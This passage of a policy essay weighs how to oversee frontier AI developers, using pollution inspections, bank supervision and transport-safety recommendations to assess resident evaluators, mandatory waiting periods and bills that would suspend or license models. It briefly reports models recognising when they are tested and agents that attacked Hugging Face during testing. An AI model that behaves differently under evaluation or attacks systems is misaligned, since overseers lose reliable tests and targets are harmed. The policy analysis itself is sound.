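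An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators, and complaints and past visits lead the regulator to suspect 20 plants, including 8 of those 10. Twenty random visits will find two extreme violators on average, while visiting the 20 suspected plants will find eight. The other two will go undetected as long as the regulator visits only plants it suspects. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so the result supports discretion only compared with choosing plants at random.

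In the same team's Gujarat audit experiment, random checks deterred auditors from lying, because an auditor who might be checked on any plant had reason to report honestly on all of them. Random inspections of the plants themselves do less, because inspecting a fairly clean plant changes little.

There are only a few frontier AI developers, so choosing which to inspect is easier than choosing where to look inside each one. Evaluators have the kind of discretion that worked in India if they can follow a lead from a suspicious log to the engineer responsible, but not if they may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. A sensible arrangement would let them spend most of their time on leads and a small share on random checks, partly to find out what they miss by following leads.

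### Several indicators, surprise checks and expiry dates

In an essay on AI's "measurement trap" in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and co-authors accept that any indicator under pressure will decay. They recommend several measures that constrain one another, each covering one aspect of a system, because a single combined score hides trade-offs between those aspects. They also want evaluators with different incentives and a permanent check on whether each measure still tracks the risk. Signs of decay would include models suddenly reaching the top scores, the best systems becoming hard to tell apart, and test results improving while real-world results do not.

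Nobody has tested these proposals as a package on AI developers. The bank-failure model provides some support, since using several indicators together identified banks that capital alone had missed. But the model combined them into one number, a practice Gasser and co-authors distrust. A combined score can still be useful for deciding whom to examine first, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof of safety.

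More indicators also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent indicators wrongly flags 5% of safe companies, about 19% of safe companies will set off at least one. Overseers will waste time if they respond to every flag, and may stop responding at all once they get used to them. They may also fail to concentrate on the most dangerous of many findings, as SVB's supervisors did.

The evidence for surprise checks is mostly indirect but persuasive. American counties had slightly cleaner air on monitored days because the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates, and keeping them secret would have cost almost nothing. Surprise checks could also catch honest mistakes at AI developers. Anthropic's filters for biological requests failed to cover some traffic for almost a year. A weekly test request sent through every route to its models would probably have revealed the gap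 within days. Surprise checks are harder to run on the models themselves, because models increasingly recognise tests without being told.

Gasser and co-authors would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, so that a test becomes invalid unless somebody shows that it still works. Many laws already have a weaker version, a duty to conduct periodic reviews. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, American agencies often treat these reviews as box-checking, though reviews often work well in other countries. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions could work well or become box-checking. If the first review leaves the compute threshold unchanged without explanation, that will be a poor sign.

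An expiry date is stronger than a review because the rule ends if nobody acts, whereas it continues if a review is neglected. That could be dangerous when legislators are deadlocked, since a safeguard would lapse along with its faulty indicator. Legislators could reduce this risk by making a stricter rule the default. For example, a compute threshold might fall tenfold on a set date unless they chose a different threshold.

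Officials can update rules quickly when they have the power and want to use it. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply. A year later the department issued a rule that covered the modified chips, and waived the usual 30-day wait so the rule took effect in less than a week, but Nvidia had been able to sell the chips in China in the meantime. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether this works.

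### A duty to answer

A milder remedy requires officials to respond to recommendations but lets them refuse. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it has no power to regulate. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The public can read the reply.

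The board has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four-fifths of its recommendations. This is only modest evidence for the duty to answer, because the figure includes recommendations to companies and others outside the department. The board may also avoid making recommendations it expects everyone to refuse, and a high adoption rate can hide long delays. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them on many main lines only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The department had a duty to answer the board for most of those years, but this did not get the systems built.

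A duty to answer still requires little work, and it deals with the common problem that nobody is responsible for a decision. If California's Attorney General had been required to answer, the public would know whether his office had looked into the complaint that OpenAI broke its own safety framework. Legislators could keep the work manageable by limiting the duty to findings from recognised auditors and detailed complaints from employees.

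### The proposals of late 2026

The main American proposals combine these remedies. Amodei wants permanent outside evaluators inside AI companies and a compulsory wait before a new model is used to help build the next one. Members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act.

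| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | Gaming and selective reporting by developers | Regulatory inaction on what the evaluators find |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Hesitation, because the wait starts without an official's decision | Misspecification of which models must wait |
| Power to suspend development (FRONTIER) | Lack of legal power | Regulatory inaction, because an official must still choose to use it |
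| Approval before release (MONITOR) | Regulatory inaction before a release | Target displacement in the tests, and danger from unreleased models |

#### Resident evaluators

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that resident evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. They would report incidents and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. A company would then find it much harder to pass a test while neglecting everything else, and evaluators could notice weak signals that never reach a formal report.

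The Gujarat experiment supports the idea only in part, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and the plants there did not. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a system closer to the one in Gujarat. According to The Decoder, it suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks governments and industry to ensure evaluators have money and access to models. If Congress adopted both ideas, an evaluator would have less to lose by writing a harsh report.

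Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. In 2024 GAO found that rotating the FDIC officials who oversee large banks could limit close relationships with the banks' managers. But each new team has to learn how the company works, and a poor handover between teams was one of the problems at SVB. Rotation would also be difficult in AI because so few organisations are qualified. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust".

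The White House has made the shortage more pressing. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. With only a few weeks to find one, a developer will probably choose an organisation it already knows.

Even excellent evaluators cannot ensure that regulators act. A resident evaluator can publish a finding, but a disaster may still follow unless someone is required to respond.

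#### A waiting period

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend that period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process of AI building better AI from running out of control.

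An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model, which then helps to build the next. It completes about three models a year. A 75-day wait between models would reduce that to just under two. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the developer could complete twelve models a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. The same rule therefore restrains a fast developer much more than a slow one. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

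With a fixed wait, officials also don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. But somebody still has to decide which models "advance the frontier". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing to a pause. A developer could release improvements in steps too small to count as advances, or describe research on capabilities as research on safety. The wait also achieves little if nobody studies the model during that time.

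Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the pretraining run it postponed, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue. This objection is strong against a voluntary delay but weaker against a legally required one, because resident evaluators could check when training ended and what the company then used the model for. The waiting period therefore depends on having those evaluators.

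#### Power to block a model

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would fill a gap in federal power, but "imminent" is a high threshold. A regulator who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe next year may have good reason to intervene and still be unable to call the danger imminent. The bill would be stronger if a lower level of concern triggered an inspection or a compulsory plan, as early triggers could in banking.

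A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October had a similar problem. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so an official who did nothing would delay the release instead of allowing it. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. Of the three bills, this one addresses hesitation most directly. Its weakness is that officials would rely heavily on test results, and developers would have a strong incentive to prepare their models for the tests. Approval before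 release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing, with their usual safeguards off.

The SAFE AI Act would come closer to covering development itself. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the models that worry its sponsors may be several generations old.

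The details of a rule can cancel out a reversed default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing. The centre could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency that misses the deadline lets models through before it has finished testing them. Without a deadline, the same agency would delay safe models, which is probably why developers want one. The only good solution is to give the agency enough staff, but ChinaTalk's discussion of who could do the checking mentions just $10 million for CAISI.

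### Cost, capture and lost time

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers to write rules that only they can afford to follow, Freedom Bunker reports. President Trump, by contrast, suggested that strong regulation would drive those companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. Both effects are possible, but a large company can profit from a costly rule if its smaller rivals suffer more. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would protect small developers, but it would not stop the largest ones from influencing an agency that depends on them for information and expertise.

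An agency that approves models could also become too cautious. The public would blame an official for approving a model that caused a disaster. If the official delayed a safe model, the developer would complain, but the patients who would have benefited from a drug the model helped discover would never know. Licensing may still be a good idea if the potential disasters are large enough, but the agency would need to weigh the benefits it delays against the harms it prevents.

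Any delay risks losing ground to foreign competitors. Amodei called his company's six-week postponement "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore use up between a sixth and a half of the American lead if Chinese developers did not wait too, and the losses would grow with each new model. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that even the best of Anthropic's current practices fall far short of what the danger requires. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argues that the company is encouraging its competitors to race by racing itself.
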